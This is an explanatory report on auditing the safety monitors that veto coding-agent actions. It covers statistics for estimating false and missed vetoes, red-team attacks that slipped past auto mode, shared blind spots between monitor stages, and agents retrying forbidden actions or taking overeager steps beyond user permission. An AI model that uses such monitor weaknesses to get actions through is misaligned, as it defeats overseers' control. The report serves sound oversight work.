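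The auditing model had to name a specific flaw in the reasoning before it could overturn a finding, and it named 621 flaws, more than three per veto. A detailed reason is therefore weak evidence that a veto was right. The model made mistakes most often when the danger was a missing safety check. The evidence listed the code that was present, and the model tended to dismiss any conclusion drawn from missing code as speculation. Vetoes for lack of permission are similarly hard to review, because the reviewer has to decide whether the user never gave permission or gave it somewhere outside the record.

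A team short of experts might use a newer model to reassess old vetoes. eBay does something similar with payments. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud detector on about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. For the blocked payments, they relied on scores from eBay's newest risk models. The detector improved on eBay's production detector, but they caution against treating the inferred values for blocked payments as true. If the earlier system blocked a payment because of something the newer models can't detect, the newer scores may be misleading.

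### Releasing a few blocked cases at random

Payment companies can also observe the missing outcomes directly by letting through a small random share of the payments they would otherwise block. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) at Booking.com describe such control groups as common in e-commerce but expensive, because the company knowingly lets some fraud succeed.

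In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how the payments company Stripe checks whether its fraud model was right to block payments. In an example with invented numbers, the model scores 100,000 out of a million payments high enough to block. The company releases a random 5% of those and waits to see which ones the cardholders dispute.

| | Payments | Known outcomes | Known frauds | Each one stands for | Estimated frauds |
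|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, allowed | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| High score, normally blocked | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the precision of the blocks is about 80%. Each released payment has a weight of 20, as with a sampled veto, which gives an estimated 80,000 frauds among the high scores. Adding the 10,000 frauds that the company missed brings the total to 90,000, so the model's recall is about 89%. Without the release, the company would know about only the 10,000 it missed.

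Stripe is more likely to release blocked payments that only just crossed the threshold, where the model is least certain, and it releases almost none of those with the highest scores. Each released payment gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of release. Suppose the company releases a fraudulent payment that had a 1 in 5 chance and a legitimate one that had a 1 in 4 chance. Their weights are 5 and 4, so precision is 5 ÷ (5 + 4), or 56%, rather than the 50% given by the raw count.

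Very small release chances make the estimates unstable, because a payment released with a chance of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. Manapat reports that Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, which is false when a fraudster tries the same card ten times. Manapat's remedy is to release or block all the payments in a session together.

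An agent monitor would need the same rule for another reason. If each attempt had its own 5% chance of release, an agent that tried a forbidden action 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. The system should draw once for each action and apply the result to every retry.

The numbers are also less favourable for agents than for payments. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, as assumed earlier, Claude Code's auto mode would veto about 48 of the 10,000, and 17% of those vetoes would be right. A team that released 5% of vetoed actions would need around 400,000 actions to collect 100 outcomes. It could then estimate precision to within about seven percentage points, but it would have deliberately allowed about 17 harmful actions.

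A fraudulent payment costs a known sum, so a company can set a monthly budget for such losses. Many agent actions could do harm that has no known limit. A team should never let a vetoed action through at random if it could destroy the only copy of something, send data or messages outside the organisation, spend money the team can't recover, expose a password, weaken a security control or disrupt a live service. The same goes for any action that could hurt people who haven't agreed to the experiment, and for suspected prompt injections, where an attacker may have chosen the action.

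Kang and colleagues offer a useful way to sort the remaining actions. They separate actions that another step can reverse exactly, or that can be undone under a stated condition, from those that can be reversed only at a cost, those that use something up for good and those with outside effects. Only the exactly reversible ones look like candidates for release, and someone should test the reversal first, because they warn that a written undo sequence doesn't prove that recovery will work. Their score also doesn't account for whether the user authorised the action. An agent that reads a private file changes nothing on the disk, but no later step can undo the disclosure.

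In practice this leaves mostly changes to development systems that someone has just backed up. A team can use random release to estimate the precision of vetoes on those changes, but it gives no information about vetoes on the excluded actions, which include the vetoes that matter most. The team has to rely on replay and judgement for the excluded actions.

### A procedure for judging vetoes

Once a team has picked its vetoes for review, it can judge them in five steps.

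1. Mix the vetoes with some actions that the monitor allowed. Show the reviewer each action, everything that happened before it and the policy in force at the time. Hide the monitor's verdict, reason and score, along with everything that happened afterwards, since a refusal message or an override would give the verdict away.
2. Ask whether the policy required a block and whether a block was desirable. For each question the reviewer answers "yes", "no" or "undecidable" and adds a sentence of explanation.
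3. Reveal the monitor's verdict and reason, the input it received, and any replay or override. The reviewer may now change an answer, but the log keeps the original too.
4. Give a random part of the sample to a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first reviewer's answers.
5. Measure agreement on the original answers. Then let the two reviewers discuss their differences, and ask a third person to settle any that remain.

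The pile includes allowed actions because, if every case were a veto, reviewers would know the verdict even when it was hidden. AEGIS also required its auditing model to form its own view first, but only instructed it to ignore the earlier verdict. People can't reliably ignore something they have just read, so withholding the verdict is safer.

Simple percentage agreement is a misleading measure when most vetoes are false. Suppose two reviewers each look at the same 100 vetoes and each find 5 that were right, but not one of the 5 is the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 cases and yet disagree about every veto that either of them thought was right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

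kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here both reviewers call 95% of vetoes false, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Their observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

Clinical reviewers do much better than that. In a pilot with 92 alerts, two researchers on the Saudi study judged each case independently and reached a kappa of 0.71 on whether the override was appropriate, but only 0.62 on whether the alert had followed its rules. The gap is small for a sample of that size, but it is a reason not to assume that the policy question is the easy one. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported values from 0.79 to 0.97. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*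 reports 0.93 on 300 overrides. Its reviewers were partly blinded. They knew that the sample might include doctors who often overrode alerts, but they didn't know any individual doctor's rate.

Teams that review agent vetoes will probably see lower agreement at first. The clinical reviewers worked from criteria written in advance, largely from published guidelines, and no comparable guideline covers whether "clean up" permits a deletion. A team can write its own criteria, try them on a pilot sample and revise them where reviewers disagree. Even then, a high kappa shows only that the reviewers apply the criteria in the same way, which they can do even if the criteria are wrong.

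Reviewers need to be able to mark a veto "undecidable", because a reviewer forced to choose will guess. In AEGIS, an auditor with doubts but no specific objection could defer, which left the original verdict standing. In a veto audit, that would count every unclear case in the monitor's favour. Reporting a range is better. If reviewers find 30 vetoes right, 50 false and 20 undecidable, precision lies between 30% (if all 20 were false) and 50% (if all 20 were right). D'Amour describes bounding outcomes for refused loans in the same way, by assuming first that all the borrowers would have defaulted and then that all would have repaid. Leaving out the 20 undecidable cases would give 37.5%, but that is accurate only if they resemble the other 80.

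The reviewer should also note what information was missing from each undecidable case. If the missing information was usually the contents of the branches, the system could start saving a copy of any branch that an agent tries to delete.

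## How do auditors detect a monitor that blocks too much?

A monitor blocks too much when its false vetoes do more harm than its extra caution prevents. Auditors therefore need to know what share of its vetoes are false and to find enough of the false ones to see what is going wrong. A single set of cases rarely serves both purposes well, so it helps to keep two review queues. The random queue is a sample in which every veto had the same chance of selection, and auditors use it to estimate the share that are false. The ranked queue lists the vetoes most likely to be false first, and reviewers work down it until they reach the number of cases they can examine properly in a given period.

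### Estimating the share of false vetoes

Suppose a monitor vetoed 4,000 actions last month. Reviewers judge a random 400 of them and find that 60 were false. The best estimate is that 15% of all the vetoes were false, but a different random 400 would have given a slightly different answer. The Wilson interval shows how far off the estimate might be:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

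Here p is the share found in the sample (0.15), n is the number of vetoes reviewed (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 11.8% to 18.8%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but is unreliable in small samples. If reviewers found no false vetoes among 20, it would give an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 16%.

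The estimate implies that between about 470 and 750 of the month's 4,000 vetoes were false. If the agents proposed 400,000 actions that month, the monitor wrongly blocked between 1.2 and 1.9 of every thousand. This is roughly its false positive rate, since nearly all the actions were acceptable. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes.

Now suppose the reviewers had instead read the top 200 vetoes in a ranked queue and found 90 false ones. That is 45%, three times the true share, because the ranking was designed to put false vetoes at the top. A better ranking would give an even higher figure for the same monitor. A queue that put the most dangerous-looking actions first would probably underestimate the true share.

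Reviewers can use the ranked queue to estimate the share of vetoes that are false if they also sample the vetoes below the cut. Suppose they read the top 200 and a random 200 of the remaining 3,800, and find 90 false vetoes in the first group and 27 in the second. Each veto in the second group represents 19, so the estimate is 90 + 27 × 19 = 603 false vetoes, or again 15%. The interval is a little wider, at about 11% to 20%, but the team finds 117 false vetoes instead of 60 with the same 400 reviews. Without the second group, reweighting could not correct the estimate, because the vetoes below the cut would have had no chance of being selected.

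### Dividing the sample by rule and severity

Even if the overall figure is 15%, one rule may be nearly always right and another wrong half the time. Auditors can check for this by stratifying the sample, which means dividing the vetoes into groups and sampling each group separately. The invented example below divides the same 4,000 vetoes by rule. The severity column rates how bad the harm would be if the veto were right.

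| Rule | Severity | Vetoes | Reviewed | False | Estimated false vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive git commands | Medium | 2,400 | 100 | 5 | 120 |
| Data exfiltration | High | 800 | 100 | 45 | 360 |
| Unfamiliar packages | Low | 600 | 100 | 15 | 90 |
| Changes to live systems | High | 200 | 100 | 15 | 30 |
| All | | 4,000 | 400 | 80 | 600 |

In the sample, 80 of 400 vetoes were false, or 20%, but the sample over-represents the less common rules. Weighting each group by its size lowers the estimate to 15%. The data exfiltration rule accounts for a fifth of the vetoes and three-fifths of the false ones, so the team should review that rule first. Stratifying also makes the estimates for rare groups more precise. A simple random sample would have included only about 20 vetoes of changes to live systems. If 3 of those were false, the confidence interval would run from 5% to 36%.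 With 15 false vetoes in the stratified sample of 100, it runs from 9% to 23%.

The share of alarms that are false can vary widely by type of risk. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran two safety monitors on a benchmark of agent behaviour and compared the alarms with the benchmark's labels. They found that 54% of the alarms about unsafe information or misinformation were false, compared with 9% of those about harmful or vulnerable code. The first category made up 15% of all alarms but about half of the false ones.

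Severity affects how many false vetoes a team should tolerate. Nine false vetoes for every right one may be acceptable when the right one saves a production database, but too many when it only stops a harmless package. The team should set the severity from the type of action before anyone judges the veto, because reviewers who set it afterwards may be tempted to rate the false vetoes as minor.

Auditors can easily divide vetoes into too many groups. Ten rules at three levels of severity make 30 groups, so a budget of 400 reviews allows about 13 for each. Finding two false vetoes in 13 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 4% to 42%. It would be more useful to compare a few broad groups each month and look more closely at whichever seems worst.

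### Ranking vetoes by how likely they are to be false

Yan and colleagues found that ranking vetoes by the monitor's own risk score, starting with those that barely crossed the threshold, hardly helps auditors find false alarms. They tested three families of openly available monitors (AgentDoG, Granite Guardian and StepGuard) in four combinations with two benchmarks. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in each combination were false, and 239 of the 510 were false overall. True and false alarms had overlapping scores, so no cutoff could separate them. The lowest-risk 5% of alarms in each combination, 27 in all, included 12 false ones, while a random order would have turned up about 13.

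These alarms were about records of agent runs and didn't come from a deployed monitor that was blocking actions. The percentages also depend heavily on how many unsafe runs each benchmark contains. For one version of AgentDoG, 45% of alarms were false on one benchmark and 9% on another, much larger one. The two monitors tested on the larger benchmark raised 4,054 alarms, of which 638 (16%) were false. The range of 39.4% to 57.9% is therefore a poor guide to what a team would find in its own log.

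The researchers' own ranking method uses positive-unlabeled learning, in which a model learns from confirmed examples of one class and a mix of unlabeled examples from both classes. Here, the confirmed examples are safe runs and the unlabeled ones are the alarms.

1. Collect 40 runs that someone has verified as safe and that raised no alarm, along with several hundred unsorted alarms.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Since the monitor created the groups, the boundary between them describes the monitor's habits and doesn't separate safe from unsafe.
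3. Shift the safe examples towards that boundary, so that they look more like the runs the monitor tends to flag. Give less weight to shifts that seem unreliable.
4. Train a scorer to rank the safe examples above the alarms, but go easy on alarms that might be false, so that training doesn't push them to the bottom.
5. Train three such scorers from different random starting points, take each alarm's median position, and train a single model that learns from this shared order.
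6. Adjust the order using the alarms' resemblance to groups of safe examples and to one another. Make larger adjustments where the three scorers are likely to agree.

The third step is necessary because the known safe runs are a biased sample. The monitor accepted all of them, so they include no false alarms, which are safe runs that it rejected. A model that learned only what accepted runs look like might repeat the monitor's mistakes.

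The table shows how many false alarms each way of ordering the queue found. PULDA, from 2023, had the best overall ranking quality of the eight earlier positive-unlabeled methods. The figures for PULDA and the new method are averages over three training runs.

| Alarms reviewed (of 510) | Expected by chance | Monitor's own score | Language-model judge | PULDA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
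| 27 (5%) | 13 | 12 | 18 | 17 | 22.7 |
| 52 (10%) | 24 | 24 | 28 | 31 | 37 |
| 104 (20%) | 49 | 50 | 50 | 53.3 | 65 |

At the 5% budget, the new method found 33.3% more false alarms than PULDA, or fewer than six extra alarms. The result is firmer on the larger benchmark, where the new method found 94 false alarms in the top 5% (about 200 alarms) and PULDA found 66. But the new method's ranking is still far from reliable. On the smaller benchmarks, it placed a false alarm above a true one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

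The researchers also tested a language-model judge by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each alarm's policy, task and record and asking it to decide afresh. It did about as well as PULDA at the smallest budget and no better than the monitor's own score at the largest. These results probably understate how well a language-model judge can do, because Qwen was a small model and already about two years old. A current frontier model might well beat both PULDA and the monitor's score without any training. A team can compare PULDA with a language-model judge on its own vetoes by having reviewers check the top 50 from each.

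The method doesn't use safety labels on the alarms for training, but the researchers used the benchmarks' labels to choose the 40 safe examples and to decide which alarms counted as false when scoring the results. A company would have to verify its own safe examples, and more of them would help, since the ranking improved steadily as the number rose from 10 to 80. It would also need the monitor's internal representations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a run. With a hosted monitor, usually only the vendor has these. Customers without them could start with the rules that have the highest false-veto share in the stratified sample.

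Using such a ranking to release vetoed actions automatically would be unsafe, because more than half of the roughly 200 top-ranked alarms on the larger benchmark were genuine. Yan and colleagues intend the queue for human reviewers and leave the monitor's decisions in force. The ranking is also likely to miss false alarms that look nothing like the known safe examples, which is another reason to keep reading a random sample.

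### Signals that need no review

Reviews are slow, so teams also track metrics they can compute from the log. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox, how often the reviewer refuses, how much delay the reviewer adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. Any of these metrics can reveal a problem early, but they can also be misleading.

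The veto rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it doesn't show whether the vetoes were correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto since mid-May had included a denial. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks, though the figure would be the same if every denial had been wrong. One Gusto engineer did say that the classifier had been right when it stopped him, but that is one person's recollection.

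A veto rate can also rise because someone chose a stricter setting. An engineering manager at Garner Health, another company in Vorwerck's article, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vetoes under that setting reflect his preference, so an auditor comparing Garner with Gusto would have to exclude them. The rate also depends on the agent and its tasks, so a more careful agent will trigger fewer vetoes even if the monitor's judgement gets worse.

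Overrides reflect human judgment more closely, but they require someone to be present. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m. If the monitor wrongly blocked something at 2 a.m., the agent had to find another way or drop the step, and the engineer may never have looked at the refusal. Where agents run unattended, a low override rate is therefore weak evidence that the monitor rarely blocks wrongly. Most overrides will come from interactive sessions, where the tasks may be quite different from those in unattended runs.

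The number of retries is an unreliable measure of false vetoes, even though a retry can suggest that the agent still thought the action was necessary. After a denial, OpenAI's Codex tells its agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and an obedient agent will give up a legitimate action as readily as a harmful one. Making that instruction firmer would reduce retries without reducing false vetoes. Package installers, meanwhile, inflate the count by retrying automatically.

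Appeals have a different bias, and there is far more data on it from social media than from coding agents. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users contest moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post. According to the European Commission, users have challenged more than 100 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms have reversed about 30% of them. Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned about half of the decisions in the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed.

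Neither figure is the platforms' error rate, because users contest only a small fraction of the billions of moderation decisions that platforms report each year. Someone who appeals has noticed the decision, knows how to contest it, cares enough to do so and presumably thinks they might win. Spammers who know they broke the rules may appeal anyway, which lowers the reversal rate, while people with good cases may give up. The two routes attract different disputes and have different judges, so they produce different rates.

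The success rate of appeals depends on which vetoes users appeal. Suppose 150 of 1,000 vetoes are false, and users appeal 30 of the false ones and 10 of the others. Even if reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they will uphold 75% of them, though only 15% of all vetoes are false. If the company then adds a one-click appeal button and users start to appeal everything, the success rate will drop towards 15% even though the monitor hasn't changed. Appeals are still worth reading because they are an easy way to find false vetoes for the ranked queue.

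The most worrying signal is users turning the monitor off. Before Auto-review, when users had to approve risky commands themselves, Trębacz and colleagues saw some switch to Full Access mode, where Codex's environment enforces no limits. Others wrote overly broad permissions, and a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command that began with "python". A monitor with too many false vetoes could plausibly drive people to do the same. The log would then lose their vetoes and mostly reflect the users whom the monitor bothers least, so it may seem to improve while the problem gets worse.

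But people also leave auto mode for the opposite reason. The Gusto engineer who told Vorwerck that the classifier had been right to stop him turns auto mode off when he works on production infrastructure, so that he can check every call by hand. He apparently worries about what the classifier might let through. Auditors who count the people who leave auto mode should also record which mode they moved to and, ideally, ask why they switched.

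If any of these signals changes suddenly, auditors should draw a new random sample of the vetoes involved, but they should still draw the regular sample when the signals are steady.

### A change to the reviewer's prompt

A monitor built on a language model can change overnight, because a few edited sentences in its prompt can alter its verdicts everywhere. The July 2026 rollback mentioned earlier undid such a change. OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program on 9 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026). Four days later came version 0.144.2. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, quotes OpenAI's release note, which states that the update "Restored the previous Guardian auto-review policy, request format, and tool behavior" after a prompting regression. ("Guardian" is another name for the reviewer.)

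Vaughan traces the fault to version 0.144.0 and writes that the new prompt led the reviewer to treat ordinary pushes to private repositories as data exfiltration. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The quoted note confirms the rollback without mentioning false vetoes, and the short changelog for 0.144.0 in Tech Dev Notes doesn't mention the reviewer's prompt. Most of the user complaints Vaughan cites appear to be about a separate OpenAI system, which screens conversations for signs of cyberattacks. An auditor who collects complaints has to check which system each one is about.

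If a new prompt makes the monitor mistake ordinary pushes for exfiltration, auditors should be able to detect the problem by comparing each rule's veto rate before and after the change. In the invented example below, the monitor reviewed 10,000 actions in the week before the change and 10,000 in the week after.

| Rule | Vetoes before | Vetoes after |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 20 | 62 |
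| Destructive deletion | 35 | 31 |
| Untrusted code | 25 | 22 |
| Weaker security settings | 20 | 17 |
| All | 100 | 132 |

Total vetoes rose from 100 to 132, which a busy team might attribute to an unusual week. But exfiltration vetoes rose from 20 to 62, while vetoes from each of the other three rules fell slightly. If the monitor reviewed the same number of actions in both periods, auditors can do a quick test by dividing the change in vetoes by the square root of the two counts added together. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The total gives 32 ÷ √232, or 2.1, which is borderline, but exfiltration gives 42 ÷ √82, or 4.6. A team that tests 40 rules every week should use a higher threshold, because about two rules would exceed 2 by chance.

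The test assumes that vetoes are independent, so each action should count once however often the agent retried it. It also needs a lot of data. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions. If a small company's denials doubled from 7 one week to 14 the next, the result would be only 1.5, which is too low to rule out chance. The vendor is often the only one with enough traffic to catch such a fault within days.

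A tripled veto rate could mean that the new prompt blocks too much or that the old one missed real leaks. Reviewers can find out which by judging the exfiltration vetoes from both weeks. Suppose 8 of the 20 earlier vetoes and 50 of the 62 later ones were false. Then each week had 12 correct vetoes, so the new prompt added 42 false vetoes and apparently no protection. If instead 54 of the 62 were correct, restoring the old prompt would be a mistake.

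Other things may have changed in the same week, such as the agent's model or the kind of work people were doing. Comparing users who have updated with users who haven't, over the same days, controls for some of these changes, though people who update early may do different work. A cleaner test is to run the old and new prompts on the same saved actions and compare their verdicts. Reviewers then need to read only the actions where the verdicts differ. Trębacz and colleagues point out that Auto-review is open source, so outside teams can also check the prompt for changes and know when to start comparing.

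### What a wrong block can cost

After a false veto, a coding agent usually just has to try once more. Direct evidence from medicine shows how much worse the consequences can be when the blocked action is urgent. Unlike the prescribing warnings described earlier, a hard stop prevents the doctor's order from going through.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly hard-stop alert in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to an alert group or a control group. They counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

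By that measure the alert worked very well. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But the trial ended early because four patients who needed immediate treatment had to wait for it, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

Four delays in 194 alerts were enough to end the trial because each one could have seriously harmed someone. That rate, about 2%, would be an excellent false-veto share for most monitors. The main outcome measure couldn't have revealed the problem, because giving up on a drug that the patient urgently needed counted as a success. The trial didn't establish whether the alert did more harm than good overall, which also depends on how many bleeds it prevented.

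Later evidence on hard stops is more favourable, though also mixed. *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-Stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018), a review of the research, found that hard stops often improved care as intended, and in some studies improved patients' health as well. But some studies reported delayed care, more frequent alerts and clinicians who avoided the part of the software where the hard stop would appear.

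For an agent monitor, the nearest equivalent to those four patients is a veto during an emergency, such as a blocked attempt to undo a faulty release while a service is down. These vetoes may be too few to affect the monthly average, so auditors should group them separately and review every one. For each, they should measure the time from the veto until the action ran or someone fixed the problem another way.

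## How do auditors detect a monitor that blocks too little?

Auditors can't work out a monitor's recall from the veto log alone, because the harmful actions it missed are among those it allowed. People usually check an allowed action only when a file goes missing or a colleague complains.

Doctors who evaluate diagnostic tests have the same difficulty. Patients with an abnormal scan usually get a biopsy, which settles whether they have cancer, but most patients with a normal scan don't. If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, their results have verification bias, mentioned earlier under missing outcomes. Cronin and Vickers, in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate this bias with a hypothetical screening programme for 500 patients.

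| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, 55 had cancer and the scan had been abnormal in 50 of them, a recall of 91%. This overstates the scan's recall for all patients, because doctors biopsied three-quarters of those with abnormal scans but only a tenth of the others. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 scales the results for each group up to its full size, as in the last column, which gives a recall of 67 out of 117, or 57%.

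A monitor's vetoes correspond to abnormal scans. A team that checked every veto and only a few allowed actions would overestimate recall in the same way, and could apply the same correction. The correction assumes that, within each group, chance decided who had a biopsy. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have. It would fail if the only allowed actions a team had checked were those that drew complaints. Complaints are mostly about harmful actions, so scaling up from those actions would greatly exaggerate the number of misses. Auditors can make the assumption true by picking allowed actions to check at random.

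Auditors also need to judge vetoed and allowed actions by the same standard. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to have an X-ray, and those who passed were supposed to get a phone call 7 to 10 days later, but some who passed had an X-ray anyway. When only the X-rays were used, the share of passing patients who had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed. An audit would have the same problem if reviewers judged vetoes by reading the record but counted allowed actions as harmless unless someone reported damage. An upload that leaked a file without anyone noticing would count as harmless, although reviewers would have called it harmful if the monitor had vetoed it. Reviewing both kinds of action in one mixed pile, as in the earlier procedure, avoids this.

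### Sampling the allowed actions

Suppose a monitor allowed 100,000 actions last month, and reviewers read a random 3,000 of them and found no harm. A sample of that size could easily miss a small share of harmful actions. If a share p of the allowed actions is harmful, the chance that n random ones include none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is 0.1% here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works for samples larger than about 30.

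Here 3/3,000 is 0.1%, so the month could still include about 100 missed harms. If the monitor also made 40 correct vetoes, its recall could be as low as 40/140, or 29%. The next table shows what the reviewers would conclude if they had found one or two harmful actions instead.

| Harmful actions found in 3,000 | Estimated missed harms | Estimated recall | Lowest recall at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
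| 0 | 0 | 100% | 29% |
| 1 | 33 | 55% | 20% |
| 2 | 67 | 38% | 16% |

One extra harmful action in the sample cuts the estimate from 100% to 55%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases, but a single missed case would have lowered that to 70%. A much larger heart study found 32 missed cases and estimated sensitivity at 65%. Finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed that estimate by only three points. A recall estimate based on few or no misses is therefore unstable, even if the reviewers read many actions.

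If 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful and the monitor misses 17% of the harmful ones, as assumed earlier, reviewers would have to read about 175,000 randomly chosen allowed actions to find 30 misses. With a random sample of a few thousand, they can detect a monitor that misses a great deal, but they can't confirm that a monitor is good.

### Adding a second detector

Auditors can look for misses more efficiently by running a second detector over the allowed actions afterwards and reading the ones it flags. This detector can be slow and very sensitive, since no agent is waiting for its result and its false alarms don't block any actions.

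Suppose the second detector flags 2,000 of the 100,000 allowed actions. Reviewers read all 2,000 and a random 1,000 of the other 98,000, the same workload as before, and again find no harm. The conclusion they can draw depends on how many of the monitor's misses the second detector would have flagged.

| Share of the monitor's misses that the second detector flags | Most missed harms at 95% confidence | Lowest recall |
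|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 98% |
| 50% | 4 | 91% |
| 20% | 12 | 77% |
| 0% | about 290 | 12% |

The calculation assumes that the second detector catches or overlooks each miss independently. In the top row, if the monitor had missed two harms, the chance of overlooking both would be only about 4%. In the bottom row, the two detectors have the same blind spot, so the 2,000 suspicious actions contribute nothing, and the smaller random sample gives a weaker bound than the original 3,000 did. A team that doesn't know how well its second detector performs on the monitor's misses should keep a large part of its budget for the random sample.

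The detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the monitor's misses it will catch, because reviewers tend to miss the same dangerous actions. In an experiment that Anthropic ran with paid testers, the testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those that auto mode had missed. Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers refused, so an auditor who knew about only those 143 would have estimated its recall at 96%, when it was really 89%.

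Auto mode's two stages are even more alike. The first stage's miss rate was 6.6% in March, against 17% for the full monitor, which implies that about two-fifths of the missed actions got past both stages. According to Anthropic, the stages receive the same input except for a final instruction, so neither can use evidence that the input leaves out. A second detector would be more useful if it worked from different evidence, such as the output of the agent's commands or a list of what had changed on the server by the end of the session.

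### Testing the monitor with seeded cases

A seeded case is a test action with a known right answer that auditors place among real actions. Harmful actions are rare, but auditors can seed as many as they need. If a monitor blocks 90 of 100 seeded harmful actions, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall on actions of that kind is 83% to 94%.

The harmful action must never run, even if the monitor allows it. In the tester experiment, only the text of the prompt was dangerous, so approving it did no damage. For an agent monitor, the safest method is to copy a real session up to some point, add the harmful action and send the result to the monitor without acting on its verdict. Using a copy also prevents an extra veto from counting towards the limit at which the agent in the real session has to stop.

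Seeded cases are limited by what their writers can think of. The writers may make the danger too obvious or write many variations of one idea, and they can't include a kind of harm that hasn't occurred to anyone. Recall on seeded cases therefore measures only how much of that collection the monitor catches. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI still had a good reason to use synthetic cases, because their internal traffic contained too few of the rarer dangers.

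Recall also depends on whether auditors count runs or individual actions. Trębacz and colleagues report a recall of 96.1% on a set called MonitoringBench, counting a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. By that measure, a monitor that blocks each harmful action only 60% of the time would still catch 94% of runs that contain three harmful actions, if its verdicts were independent. A false veto elsewhere in the run could also count as a catch.

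Seeded cases also lose their value once the monitor's developers have tuned it on them. Apollo Research, which attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request, shared some successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which a team retesting only the old misses would not have found.

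Auditors can use even an unrepresentative collection of seeded cases to detect change. If a monitor blocked 90 of 100 cases in October and blocks 70 of the same 100 in November, something has probably gone wrong, whatever its recall on real actions.

### Anthropic's published miss rates

Miss rates in Anthropic's tests of auto mode have ranged from 5.7% to 17%. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts and percentages.

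| Test | Harmful actions | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic data exfiltration, March | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Commands from the tester experiment, August | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, before and after strengthening | not given | 12%, then 7% | not calculable |

Each test in the table used different actions, so the drop from 17% to 7% can't be read as a steady improvement. The two March results came from the same monitor, and their intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Exfiltration attempts are probably easier to recognise, since sending a password to an unknown server looks wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for. To judge an overeager action, the monitor has to work out how far the user's permission went, and Anthropic found that most of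 the mistakes happened at this step. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate as low as 6.3% only because there were so many more synthetic cases.

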